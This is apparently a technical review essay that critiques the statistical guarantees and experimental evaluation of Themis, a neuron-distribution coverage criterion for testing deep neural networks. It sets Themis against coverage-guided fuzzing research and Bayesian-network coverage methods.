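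*Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* (Wolinski and Arbel, 2022) studies a neuron's weighted sum before the activation function is applied. For a fixed input and randomly drawn weights, this sum provably approaches a normal distribution as the layers become infinitely wide. The randomness in Themis is different because it keeps the weights fixed and varies the input. Wolinski and Arbel also ran CIFAR-10 photographs through randomly initialized networks of finite width and found that the normal assumption mostly failed.

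The argument for normality is stronger when the noise is slight. A neuron's response to a small enough disturbance is nearly linear, so the change in its response is roughly a weighted sum of the noise in each pixel. If the pixel noise is normal, so is the sum. But this holds for one image at one noise strength, and Themis pools responses for each neuron across many images and a range of strengths. Suppose half the images give normal responses with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other half give normal responses with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. The pooled responses then have a standard deviation of 0.71, and 1.7% of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution. Huang and colleagues expect to find errors among these extreme responses.

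With stronger noise, the activation function matters too. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is −1 on a clean image, and noise adds a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The clean activation is 0, and the noisy one is also 0 unless the noise adds more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The sensitivity is therefore exactly zero in 84% of cases and positive in the rest. Its overall mean is 0.083 and its standard deviation is 0.26.

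A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put more than a third of the responses below zero, where there are none, and only 0.02% above 1, where there are actually 2.3%. However, if a neuron's weighted sum stays well above zero with and without noise, ReLU leaves it unchanged and the response stays normal.

Themis's pseudocode uses absolute differences, which adds another distortion. If the signed responses are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their absolute values have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation puts 9% of its probability below zero, although absolute values can't be negative.

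The ReLU neuron above would easily pass Huang and colleagues' check that the inferred means vary by less than 10%. With 10,000 images, the estimate of its average sensitivity would typically be off by about 3%, even though its distribution is far from normal. A direct check of normality would look at the distribution's shape, for example by counting how many responses lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.

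### The search changes what it samples

Even if the network's responses to random noise are normally distributed, only the first round samples them fairly, because later rounds add inputs from gradient ascent. Those inputs are good candidates for errors, but they don't show how the network responds to random noise.

For example, suppose a neuron's responses to random noise have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the first round records 10,000 of them. Gradient ascent then produces 10,000 more, centred on 3 with the same standard deviation. The combined list has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8, with humps at 0 and 3. A Markov chain fitted to this list will settle close to 1.5 however long it runs, because that is the list's mean, even though the neuron's mean response to random noise is still 0.

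Some of the perturbations in the experiments involve little randomness, even in the first round. FGSM, one of the three attacks, always makes the same change to a given image at a given strength.

The tester could fix this by keeping two lists of inputs, estimating each neuron's distribution only from the randomly perturbed inputs and using those from gradient ascent only to look for errors.

Huang and colleagues found more faults where sensitivity was greater, which is a good reason to search by gradient ascent. But the guarantee needs the stronger condition that few or no errors occur where sensitivity is low. There is no particular reason to expect a search for large responses to find the images that change class after a very small response.

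### What a Monte Carlo standard error of zero means

The Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE) reflects only the precision of the computation, but Huang and colleagues treat it as a measure of how far the inferred distribution might be from the true one.

Vehtari (2020) illustrates the difference in *How many iterations to run and how many digits to report* by fitting a straight line to summer temperatures from 1952 to 2013 at Kilpisjärvi in Finnish Lapland. The estimated warming is 1.9 degrees per century, with a Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE) of 0.013 degrees. But the data are compatible with trends across a wide 90% interval, from 0.65 to 3.2 degrees. Running the chain four times as long would halve the MCSE but barely change the interval. For greater certainty that summers there are warming, Vehtari suggests collecting more data as an alternative to a longer run.

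The same arithmetic applies to a neuron. Let s be the standard deviation of its sensitivities and n the number of test inputs. With a prior wide enough not to matter, the posterior standard deviation of its mean sensitivity is about s/√n. Dividing by the square root of the effective sample size (ESS) gives

MCSE ≈ s / √(n × ESS).

Here are two invented neurons, each with 2,000 effective draws.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
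|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of sensitivities (s) | 0.5 | 50 |
| Test inputs (n) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Posterior standard deviation of the mean | 0.005 | 1.58 |
| MCSE | 0.0001 | 0.035 |
| MCSE to three decimals | 0.000 | 0.035 |

Themis would count neuron A as converged and neuron B as unconverged. The tester could make B count as converged without running any new tests, because a chain with slightly more than 10 million effective draws would bring B's MCSE below 0.0005. That would take a lot of computing, but test inputs and Markov chain draws are interchangeable in the formula, even though only test inputs can reveal an error.

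Rescaling B's weights can also make Themis count it as converged, without a longer chain. If B uses ReLU, dividing its incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's predictions unchanged. But B's sensitivities become 100 times smaller and its MCSE falls to 0.00035, which Themis counts as converged. The coverage score can therefore differ between two networks that fail on exactly the same inputs.

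Whether a neuron counts as converged depends on how the software rounds the MCSE, which Themis gets from a summary function in ArviZ. In a 2024 copy of the source code, ArviZ rounds it to three decimals by default, so a displayed zero means anything below about 0.0005. The function's documentation gives the default as two decimals, which would raise the cut-off to 0.005, but the example in the documentation shows three. If a user asks for unrounded numbers, almost no neuron that reacts to noise would ever count as converged. Huang and colleagues don't name the version or the rounding they used.

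At three decimals and 2,000 effective draws, a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.5 converges after about 500 test inputs, and a neuron that never reacts converges immediately. Themis generated 21,399 test inputs on average before its coverage reached 100%. If all of them went into the estimates, any neuron with a standard deviation below about 3.3 would count as converged by then, so coverage would mostly reflect the number of inputs and the scale of the activations.

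Vehtari and colleagues write that judging whether an MCSE is small enough requires knowledge of the subject. An error of 0.001 is negligible for a neuron whose responses are in the hundreds but serious for one whose responses are around 0.002. Using one cut-off for every neuron doesn't account for this difference in scale, and Huang and colleagues' tests of different cut-offs don't address the problem.

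The 95% figure has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues say that a neuron's distribution has converged with 95% probability when the Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE) equals zero "within a confidence interval" of 95%. Ordinarily, a 95% interval based on the MCSE extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and about 95% of repeated runs produce an interval that contains the exact posterior mean. This holds whether the posterior was computed from ten images or ten million.

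Even if 95% were the chance that one neuron's distribution is right, the chance that all of them are right would be much lower. If the neurons were independent, it would be 0.95¹², or 54%, for the twelve neurons in Huang and colleagues' example, and practically zero for 1,000 neurons. Neurons in a real network are correlated, so these figures are only illustrative, but Huang and colleagues do not explain in their paper how a confidence level for each neuron becomes the same level for the whole network.

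### Would a better diagnostic help?

R-hat is the most widely used of the other checks on a Markov chain. The user runs several chains from different starting points and compares the spread of the pooled draws with the spread within each chain. If the chains have settled in different places, the pooled spread is larger and R-hat is above 1. Vehtari and colleagues recommend using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01.

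The traditional R-hat can miss serious problems. In one simulation, Vehtari and colleagues gave one of four chains a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional R-hat stayed well below the older limit of 1.1. Their version, which uses the ranks of the draws, detects the fault. They also point out that R-hat is usually computed for the posterior mean and gives little information about the tails, which matter for conclusions about rare events, so they propose a separate effective sample size for extreme values.

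A tester could add all these checks to Themis, and it would be good practice. But the checks only test whether the chain has sampled the posterior correctly. The posterior here is a distribution over possible values of a neuron's mean, so its tail contains unlikely values of that mean. The failing inputs are in the tail of a different distribution, that of responses to individual noisy images. Four fully converged chains could therefore agree to many decimals on the mean of a list that contains no errors.

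### The same posterior by algebra

For the simplest version of Themis's model, no chain is necessary. Take a neuron whose sensitivities are normal with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation σ, and give μ a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ. A prior like this, which leads to a posterior of the same family, is called conjugate. After n measurements with average x̄, the posterior for μ is normal, with

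variance = 1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

mean = variance × (m/τ² + n x̄/σ²).

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the measured average, and the measured average gets more weight as n grows. For neuron A above, with an average sensitivity of 0.2 and a prior with m = 0 and τ = 1, a pocket calculator is enough to compute the posterior mean of 0.199995 and standard deviation of 0.005.

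If σ is also unknown, a joint conjugate prior for μ and σ still gives an exact posterior. If the tester prefers separate priors, a computer can evaluate the posterior on a fine grid of values of μ and σ.

The exact formula involves no random draws, so it has no Monte Carlo error. A version of Themis that used the formula and kept the same convergence rule would report 100% coverage after the first round, whatever the test inputs were. Themis has unconverged neurons only because it uses simulation to estimate something it could compute exactly.

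MCMC would be worth the extra computation for a more realistic model. Such a model could include a separate probability that a neuron doesn't react at all, to account for the many zeros that ReLU produces, give each image its own spread, or describe many neurons jointly. These models usually have too many unknowns to estimate with a formula or a grid. They would describe the responses better than a single normal distribution does, but a converged chain would still only have estimated the distribution from the inputs the tester had tried.

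### An error that leaves the average unchanged

Suppose all the problems so far have been solved, and a tester applies random noise to images. A neuron's response has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that one noisy image in 10,000 falls in a region where the response is 5 and the network makes an error.

This region shifts the neuron's mean from 0 to 0.0005 and its standard deviation from 1 to 1.0012. With 10,000 test inputs, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.01 and the estimated standard deviation by 0.007, so neither can show whether the region exists. The estimates would look excellent even if no input fell in the region, which has a 37% chance of happening with 10,000 inputs (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) and a 90% chance with 1,000.

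The fitted normal distribution also underestimates how often extreme responses occur. It implies that a response of 5 or more occurs about once in 3.5 million images, but the actual rate is about once in 10,000. A camera recording 30 frames a second would produce such an image roughly every six minutes if the noise were independent between frames.

Huang and colleagues are right that a neuron's distribution includes the responses that cause faults, in the sense that it assigns them a probability. But knowing that a response of 5 has some small probability doesn't give the tester an image that produces it, or show what the network outputs for that image. To find an error, the tester has to run the network on a failing input.

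Estimating each neuron's distribution separately is also a problem because a data flow consists of all the neurons' activations together. Suppose the network errs only when two particular neurons are both more than two standard deviations above their means. If both activations are normally distributed, each is that high on 2.3% of noisy images. Both are that high on about one image in 1,900 if the neurons are independent, on 2.3% if they always rise together, and on none if one always falls when the other rises. A tester who knew both distributions perfectly still couldn't tell which case applied. A network with thousands of neurons has far more combinations.

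In their limitations section, Huang and colleagues concede a "significant probability" of missing a tiny portion of the fault-inducing data flows, which they attribute to samples that happen to form the wrong normal distribution. But in the example above, the tests miss the error even though the estimated distribution is almost exactly right. A significant probability of a miss also seems hard to reconcile with a 95% probability of full coverage.

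### What a run without errors certifies

A tester can get a valid 95% statement from much simpler reasoning. Suppose random noise makes the network fail with an unknown probability p, and n independent random tests find no error. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the error probability of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

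If 1,000 tests produce no errors, the upper limit on the error probability is 0.3%. With 10,000 error-free tests, it is 0.03%. If all of Themis's 21,399 inputs had been random and error-free, the limit would have been about one in 7,100. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free tests. For much smaller probabilities, simple counting requires too many tests, and testers need the rare-event methods described later.

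The "95%" means that if the true error probability were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such test runs would find no errors. A Bayesian calculation that starts with all values of p equally likely gives almost the same number, again by algebra. The reasoning doesn't require normal distributions or access to the neurons.

The rule requires the tests to be independent draws from the images and noise that the tester cares about, so inputs chosen by gradient ascent don't count. The limit applies only to those images and that noise, so a run without errors in light rain is no evidence about fog. If the tests find errors, as Themis's tests did, the tester needs a different formula, which gives a higher limit of about 4.7/n for one error in n tests.

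The rule of three puts a limit on how often the network fails. Themis's guarantee concerns whether testing has found all the ways it fails, which is far harder to establish. If a network had 100 separate error regions, each with a probability of one in 10,000, then 30,000 random tests would have a 95% chance of hitting any particular region, but would miss about five regions on average. The chance of hitting all 100 would be below 1%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 76,000 tests, but a tester can only calculate that number by knowing how many regions there are and how likely each one is, and nobody knows either for a real network.

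### What the criterion is still good for

An unconverged neuron is more informative than a converged one. Its responses vary a lot, in absolute terms, given the number of inputs tested so far. If large responses tend to go with errors, such neurons are reasonable targets for gradient ascent, even if the coverage score is meaningless. The score also gives a test run a stopping point that doesn't depend on how long a tester is willing to wait, provided everyone uses the same chain length and rounding.

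A tester can get the same information faster by computing the standard error, s/√n, for each neuron, which is 0.005 for neuron A and 1.58 for neuron B. It falls only when the tester runs more inputs, not when the chain runs longer. The tester could also use it after retraining. If a neuron's average response to the same random noise has moved by several standard errors, the network now reacts to that noise differently, and earlier test results may no longer apply to it.

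## Does Themis find more errors than coverage-guided fuzzing?

Huang and colleagues report that Themis found 3.78 times as many errors as existing coverage criteria did, averaged over ten networks. Themis could be useful even if its 95% guarantee doesn't hold, because a search can work well for reasons other than the ones its designers give. But each method ran until it met its own stopping rule, and the methods generated very different numbers of tests, so the 3.78 depends on how long each method searched as well as how effectively.

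### The experiment

Three of the ten networks, the LeNets, classify handwritten digits, and two detect malware, one in PDF files and the other in Android apps. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, while ResNet56 and DenseNet121 classify the smaller photographs of CIFAR-10. The last network, DAVE-2, processes road images from a driving dataset.

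Huang and colleagues perturbed the inputs in four ways. Gaussian noise adds a random, normally distributed amount to each pixel. FGSM shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. PGD does this in several smaller steps and keeps the total change to any pixel within ε. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small change that makes the network misclassify the input. They applied each perturbation at five strengths, with ε running from 0.1 to 0.5 for FGSM and PGD.

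The upper end of that range allows very large changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, an ε of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey, because every pixel is within 0.5 of the middle of the scale. The attacks wouldn't do exactly that, but they may alter an image so much that a changed prediction is no longer an error. Huang and colleagues don't report checking whether people could still recognise the images.

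The baselines were DeepXplore, DeepGauge, DeepImportance and Surprise Adequacy. Huang and colleagues took one coverage criterion from each and used it to select perturbed inputs, so the experiment did not test DeepXplore's own gradient search. They used DeepXplore's neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 and DeepGauge's k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron. DeepImportance identifies the neurons most important to the prediction, groups their training activations into clusters and measures how many clusters the tests reach. Surprise Adequacy scores how unusual an input's activations are compared with the training data, then measures how much of the range of scores the tests cover.

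Every method ran until its own coverage score reached 100%, which is hard to explain for the baselines. Themis took about three minutes per network on average and was 27.1% slower than the baselines, which implies that they took about two and a half. Yet DeepHunter averaged only 75.8% k-multisection coverage after 24 hours. Vekariya and colleagues stopped when coverage had levelled off, and the failing inputs they had found by then covered between 75% and 89% of the sections. Full coverage is hard to reach because inputs rarely land in some sections. If one input in 10,000 lands in a particular section, that section has a 16% chance of still being uncovered after 18,501 independent inputs, the average number used with the DeepGauge criterion in the Themis experiment.

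The high neuron coverage that Huang and colleagues report is just as puzzling. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, used the same threshold of 0.5 on a ResNet56 and a DenseNet121, and coverage stayed below 7% on both, even with a method designed to raise it. They used sets of only 100 images and rescaled the activations in each layer to run from 0 to 1, which could account for much of the gap if Huang and colleagues did no rescaling. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled, only that they followed the fuzzing setup in MindSpore.

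### Errors per test

The methods generated these numbers of test inputs on average before they stopped.

| Method | Test inputs | Themis's inputs as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Themis | 21,399 | 1.00 |
| DeepXplore | 3,774 | 5.67 |
| DeepGauge | 18,501 | 1.16 |
| DeepImportance | 20,052 | 1.07 |
| Surprise Adequacy | 26,757 | 0.80 |

Themis used more than five times as many tests as DeepXplore, but fewer than Surprise Adequacy. Huang and colleagues show the error counts only in a chart, so the number of errors per test has to be calculated from the averages. The result depends on how they calculated the 3.78 figure.

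The reported ratio may be Themis's errors divided by the baselines' average. The four baselines averaged 17,271 inputs and Themis used 24% more, so Themis would have found about three times as many errors per input. The ratio may instead be the average of four separate ratios, one for each baseline. In that case, Themis would score 2.17 even if all five tools found the same number of errors per input, because DeepXplore used so few inputs. If the baselines were equally productive, Themis would then have found about 1.7 times as many errors per input as they did. Either way, Themis keeps some advantage after allowing for the number of inputs.

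Some of that advantage may come from counting the same failure repeatedly. In the pseudocode, each iteration perturbs all the images again and adds every changed prediction to the list of errors. The search ran for about 12 iterations on average. An image that fails in the first iteration will often fail again when the noise gets stronger, and Themis would record it each time. DeepHunter removes failing mutants from its pool, but Huang and colleagues don't say whether the baselines' fuzzer did the same. Counting the original images that led to at least one error would have avoided the problem.

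Even when every method runs to 100% coverage, the amount of testing can still differ. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Sui (2026) ran three versions of a fuzzer on networks that recognise traffic signs. All three reached 100% neuron coverage, but one found 19,229 errors and another found 75,208, mainly because it could try more inputs per second.

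### What the correlations measure

Huang and colleagues mainly compare methods by a correlation rather than by the number of errors found. For each network and type of perturbation, they correlate the network's error rate at each noise strength with the number of errors a method found at that strength. Themis has 40 correlations, one for each combination of ten networks and four perturbations, and they range from 0.70 to 0.95. The baselines' 160 correlations range from −0.89 to 0.79, although the paper's introduction gives their maximum as 0.59. Eleven of the 160 are at least 0.7, which Huang and colleagues call strong.

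Each correlation appears to rest on only five points, one for each noise strength. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only four of Themis's 40 do. The 40 correlations are much more convincing together. If there were no relationship, a five-point correlation would still reach 0.70 about 9% of the time, but all 40 reach it, which is far too many to attribute to chance, even allowing for some dependence between the experiments.

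If anything, the values are too consistent. Even if the true correlation were 0.8 everywhere, only about half of the correlations computed from five points would fall between 0.70 and 0.95, because of sampling variation. Perhaps each correlation is based on more runs than the paper describes. Huang and colleagues don't report the number of repetitions or any margins of error.

The relationship is probably real, but it isn't good evidence of a better search, because random testing without any search can produce it too. If a network's error rates at five strengths are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, running 1,000 random tests at each strength will find about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 errors. The correlation is almost exactly 1, higher than any of Themis's.

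So it is the baselines' results that are surprising. Of their 160 correlations, 72 are negative and only 11 are strong, fewer than the 15 or so expected by chance. The stopping rule could explain this. Suppose a method reaches full coverage after 10,000 inputs under weak noise, with 10% of them failing, but after only 1,000 inputs under strong noise, with half of them failing. It then finds 1,000 errors under weak noise and 500 under strong noise, even though the network fails more often under strong noise.

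Themis's stopping rule works the opposite way, running more tests when activations vary more. Huang and colleagues count this as a strength, but a method that tests longer when errors are common will show a high correlation whether or not it chooses good tests.

Huang and colleagues cite Harel-Canada and colleagues for the idea that 0.7 is a strong correlation. Harel-Canada and colleagues applied that level to a different question, whether test sets with higher coverage contain more successful attacks. The Themis experiment can't be used to answer that question, because every run in the main comparison ends at 100% coverage, so there is no variation in coverage to compare with the errors.

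### Retraining, running time and conflicting figures

Huang and colleagues retrained each network on the errors that each method had found. They report accuracy gains of 0.21% to 8.77% with Themis and 0.01% to 3.48% with the baselines, and say that Themis's gains were 14.7 times as large on average. But later in the paper they give a gain of 11.56% for DenseNet121 under PGD, which is above both ranges.

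The 14.7 figure is probably an average of ratios, and very small gains can inflate such an average. A gain of 0.21% is 21 times a gain of 0.01%, though neither would matter much to a user. The largest gains in the two ranges differ by a factor of only 2.5. Themis also supplied more errors to train on, which Huang and colleagues name as the main reason for its advantage. They would have had to retrain on the same number of errors from each method to find out whether those from Themis were more instructive.

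The Themis paper reports the extra running time as 27.1% in its results but 20% in its discussion of limitations. At the higher figure, Themis found about three times as many errors per second as the baselines.

The neuron counts for some networks besides the LeNets also look wrong. Huang and colleagues list 35,410 neurons for the PDF malware network and 15,230 for the Android one. Harel-Canada and colleagues list the same numbers for two networks that read digits. For DAVE-2, Huang and colleagues give 1,560 neurons and Harel-Canada and colleagues give 82,669. These discrepancies don't change the error counts, but they would make the experiment harder to repeat.

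### The comparisons that are missing

The simplest missing comparison is one where every method, including random perturbation, gets the same number of inputs or the same amount of time. Without random perturbation as a baseline, nobody can tell how many of the errors Themis found were due to its search and how many would have turned up just from adding noise to enough images.

The evaluation also lacks a version of Themis without the Markov chains. Such a version could apply gradient ascent to all the neurons, instead of only the unconverged ones, and stop after a fixed number of rounds. If it found as many errors as Themis, the statistical model would not be improving the search.

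There is some reason to expect that Themis's advantage comes mostly from gradients. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) set out to replicate a study by Yan and colleagues. That earlier study had found that a coverage-driven method uncovered fewer defects than a gradient-based one and improved networks' robustness less. Themis uses gradients to increase neurons' responses, whereas the baselines in its experiment use coverage to select perturbed inputs, and this difference alone could explain its advantage. In the FGSM, PGD and CW experiments, the perturbations already use gradients to cause errors, so running those attacks without any coverage criterion would be another useful control.

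No independent replication of Themis appears to exist. Guo and colleagues list 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing published by May 2025, and none of them repeats the Themis experiment. The 3.78 figure therefore rests on a single set of experiments by the people who designed the method. A search for replications may also turn up an older, unrelated tool called Themis, which tests software for fairness.

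### Does higher coverage mean more errors?

Themis's advantage also means less if the methods it beat are weak, and researchers had doubts about those methods well before 2024. In the best-known challenge, Harel-Canada and colleagues built attacks that deliberately raise neuron coverage, because earlier studies had found that existing attacks barely change it.

Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term to the objectives of two attacks, CW and PGD. The term penalises the difference between a layer's activations and a perfectly even spread. This pushes less active neurons towards the average, so more of them exceed the coverage threshold. A weight sets the importance of even activations relative to causing an error. By varying this weight and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They then correlated each set's neuron coverage with its attack success rate, the share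 of its images that the network got wrong.

Eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds gave 64 combinations. Only two had a strong positive correlation, both for the same digit network under CW, and 33 had a negative one. Images with higher coverage also tended to look less natural, scoring lower on automatic measures of realism in 44 of 64 cases.

Raising coverage reduced the number of errors in this experiment. On average, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images with the weight at zero, 53% at a weight of 1, and 35% at 100,000. Part of this drop is unsurprising, since an attack that must also even out the activations has less freedom to cause an error. The drop shows that coverage can be a harmful goal when it competes with a more direct one, but it does not show that a fuzzer with no other guide would do better without coverage. Most of the correlations are also weak. Averaged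 over the networks, they are between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, which looks more like no relationship than a harmful one. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not regard neuron coverage as useless.

Larger test sets usually have both higher coverage and more errors, even if coverage doesn't predict errors. Later studies have dealt with this complication too. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues that compared test sets of equal size containing different proportions of adversarial examples. Surprise-based coverage rose with the proportion of errors, but measures based on individual neurons' outputs did not. Guo and colleagues also describe 2025 work by Zhou and colleagues, in which higher coverage on some measures was associated with more errors, but the result depended on the test set's size, the dataset and the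 kind of mutation.

Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rise with the number of different classes in a test set, at least when there are few classes. They may therefore be reasonable measures of variety, which is useful but not the same as finding errors.

Nobody seems to have tested Themis's own score this way on sets of equal size, though doing so would take little effort. A tester could build sets of 1,000 inputs with 0%, 10% and 20% failing inputs and check whether their scores differ. Sets with more errors might even get lower scores, because the score counts neurons whose estimates have settled and failing inputs tend to have larger responses.

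Researchers can also make a fuzzer much better at raising coverage without learning whether it finds more errors. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) treats the choice of mutations as a two-player game. It divides each image into nine regions. One player picks a region, and the other picks a change in contrast or brightness, or a blur. The reward is the increase in coverage. The fuzzer chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search, a method developed for board-game programs.

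The search builds a tree of possible moves and repeatedly tries out promising branches. It gives each option a score of

v + e √(ln N / n),

where v is the option's value so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often it has visited the position before it, and e sets how strongly the search favours less familiar options. Suppose e is 1 and the search has visited a position 12 times. An option with a value of 0.3 after ten tries scores 0.80, while one with a value of 0.2 after two tries scores 1.31, so the search tries the second one next. It then plays random moves from there, measures the coverage and updates the values along the path.

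Monte Carlo tree search uses random numbers to look for the moves with the highest reward. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a different method that also uses random numbers, but it visits values in proportion to their probability. Tree search has no target distribution and no rule for accepting or rejecting a step.

Demir and colleagues compared their fuzzer with TensorFuzz and their own version of DeepHunter, allowing each about 1,000 new inputs. Their fuzzer raised coverage the most in nearly every comparison. On LeNet-1, it covered an average of 205 new cases by TensorFuzz's distance measure, compared with 29 for DeepHunter and fewer than one for TensorFuzz. Between 6% and 18% of its LeNet-1 inputs caused errors, depending on the coverage criterion. But Demir and colleagues give no error rates for the other two fuzzers, so it's unclear whether the extra coverage led to more errors.

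### Coverage-guided fuzzing in 2026

The largest recent comparison, by Vekariya and colleagues, suggests that the choice of criterion makes little difference. They combined seven criteria, not including Themis's, with three ways of choosing seeds on four image datasets, for a total of 84 configurations. The fuzzers found about 1.5 million failing inputs.

They then retrained the networks on the failing inputs from one criterion and tested them on failing inputs from the others. Average accuracy on such inputs rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, with small differences between the criteria. Accuracy on the original test images mostly stayed within about three percentage points of its earlier level. In the Themis experiment, the gains from different methods differed by an average factor of 14.7. The two experiments used different networks and perturbations, but this contrast is another reason to suspect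 that unequal numbers of errors contributed substantially to Themis's result.

Fuzzing can raise a coverage criterion's score without targeting that criterion. On CIFAR-100, fuzzing guided by k-multisection coverage produced failing inputs that covered 75.8% of the sections. Failing inputs from fuzzing guided by distance from the class centre in the last layer, which ignores individual neurons, covered 79.8%.

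The average running times differed far more than the results, ranging from about two hours to more than two days. On CIFAR-100, the class-centre criterion took 126 minutes and k-multisection coverage took six and a half days. A tester who wants failing inputs for retraining has little reason to use the slower criterion.

How the fuzzer chose its seeds mattered more. With TensorFuzz's rule, which repeatedly picks from a small group of recent inputs, retraining on CIFAR-100 raised accuracy on failing inputs by about 24 points and lowered accuracy on the original test images by 43. When Vekariya and colleagues spread the mutations over more seeds, accuracy rose by 84 points on failing inputs and slightly on the original images.

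All the configurations used some form of coverage guidance, though, and the same kinds of mutation, such as fog, blur and changes in brightness. The similar results could mean that all seven criteria help equally, or that none of them helps and the mutations alone account for the errors found. Vekariya and colleagues did not test an unguided fuzzer, so they could not tell these explanations apart. A year earlier, Guo and colleagues had criticized the field for the same gap, writing that the effect of coverage guidance on generating inputs remains "insufficiently explored".

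Zhang and Sui instead made the tests faster. Their fuzzer handles all the seeds for a network together, mutating, running and checking up to 199 images in one pass through the graphics processor. Half of the rounds use gradients to choose the mutation, and the rest add random noise or push pixels towards the limits the tester has set. The fuzzer doesn't use a statistical model of the neurons.

On CIFAR-100, the batched fuzzer ran more than 500 tests per second, compared with 15 for a version that processed one image at a time. It found about 60,000 errors in one minute per network, while the slower version found 14,562 even though it had one minute per seed. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the batched fuzzer found only 1.4 to 1.5 times as many errors.

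These gains probably overstate the improvement over existing tools. Zhang and Sui wrote the slower version themselves to represent fuzzers such as DeepHunter, but DeepHunter already processes images in batches. Their fuzzer also returns failing inputs to the pool with high priority, so many of the 60,000 errors may be slight variations on one another.

Even so, faster software alone produced an increase about as large as Themis's 3.78, and it reduced the running time, whereas Themis took 27.1% longer. Themis could run its tests in large batches too, but it would benefit less, because its Markov chains take most of the time. Running the inputs and comparing activations ten times faster would only cut the LeNet-1 total from 160 seconds to about 136. A plain fuzzer runs no Markov chains, so it could use nearly all the time saved to try more inputs.

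## What other neuron-level quantities have been given a probability model?

Themis fits a separate distribution to each neuron's response to noise and does not model how neurons behave together. Other researchers have put probability models on groups of neurons, on the bits that store a network's weights, and on activations without noise. Of these, only the work on stored weights uses MCMC to infer a distribution.

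### Bayesian networks over hidden features

A Bayesian network is a diagram of random quantities. Arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others, and each quantity has a table of probabilities. It is not a kind of neural network. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) uses one to summarise what a neural network's layers do on a given dataset. The neural network always gives the same output for the same input, so the only randomness comes from drawing an input from the dataset.

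They first reduce each layer to a few numbers. They run the training images through the network, record the weighted sums in a layer's neurons, and look for informative combinations of those sums. One of their methods, principal component analysis, picks the combinations that vary most across the images, and another, independent component analysis, looks for combinations that are as statistically independent as possible. Each combination is a "hidden feature", and a layer of 42 neurons might be reduced to two or three of them.

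Next they divide each feature's range into intervals, for example of equal width or with equal numbers of training images. They can also add two open-ended intervals, one for values below the training range and one for values above it.

The tables then record how often inputs fall in each interval. A feature in the first layer of the model has a single set of frequencies, while a feature in a later layer has a separate set for every combination of intervals in the previous layer. The method infers probabilities by counting, without a Markov chain.

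Berthier and colleagues define two kinds of coverage on these tables. Feature coverage is the share of a feature's intervals reached by at least a small fraction ε of the test inputs, averaged over all features. Dependence coverage applies the same rule to the entries in the later layers' tables. It doesn't penalise a test set a second time for an interval it hardly reaches.

In the paper's example, three layers have two features each, and every feature has two intervals. The tests reach all the intervals, so feature coverage is 100%. Each of the four later features has a table of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries. Two of those tables have one entry with probability zero, which represents a combination that the tests missed and that feature coverage can't detect. Dependence coverage is therefore (8/8 + 8/8 + 7/8 + 7/8)/4, or about 94%.

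Because coverage depends on the fraction of tests that reach an interval, more testing can lower the score. If ε is 1% and one of 100 tests reaches an interval, the interval counts as covered. If another 100 tests all miss it, the fraction falls to 0.5% and the interval no longer counts as covered.

### Solving for a missing interval

To raise coverage, Berthier and colleagues use concolic testing, which alternates concrete runs of the network with symbolic analysis, here by solving equations and inequalities. The search picks an interval that few tests reach and the existing test whose feature value is closest to it. It then uses a linear programming solver to look for a new image that puts the feature inside the interval while keeping the largest change to any pixel as small as possible. The constraints describe the network's arithmetic up to the feature's layer.

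The search runs the solver's image through the real network. If the image is close enough to the original but gets a different prediction, it counts as an error. The search then updates the tables and picks another interval.

The solver's image often misses its target. Berthier and colleagues attribute this to the detail lost in reducing neurons to features, but the features are exact weighted sums, so this explanation seems incomplete. The treatment of ReLU is a more likely cause. The constraints, as written in the paper, require only that a neuron's activation be at least zero and at least its weighted sum, whereas the true activation equals the larger of the two, so the solver can use activations that the network would never produce.

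The experiments used two small networks that read handwritten digits. Each run started from 10, 100 or 1,000 correctly classified images and lasted at most 100 iterations. Between 10% and 60% of the iterations produced a new test, but coverage stayed flat for long stretches between jumps, because a test that gets closer to an interval without reaching it doesn't raise the score. Most errors appeared in the first 30 to 40 iterations, and mostly in runs that included the open-ended intervals outside the training range. Berthier and colleagues don't compare the number of errors with another method's, so it's unclear whether modelling features helps to find more of them.

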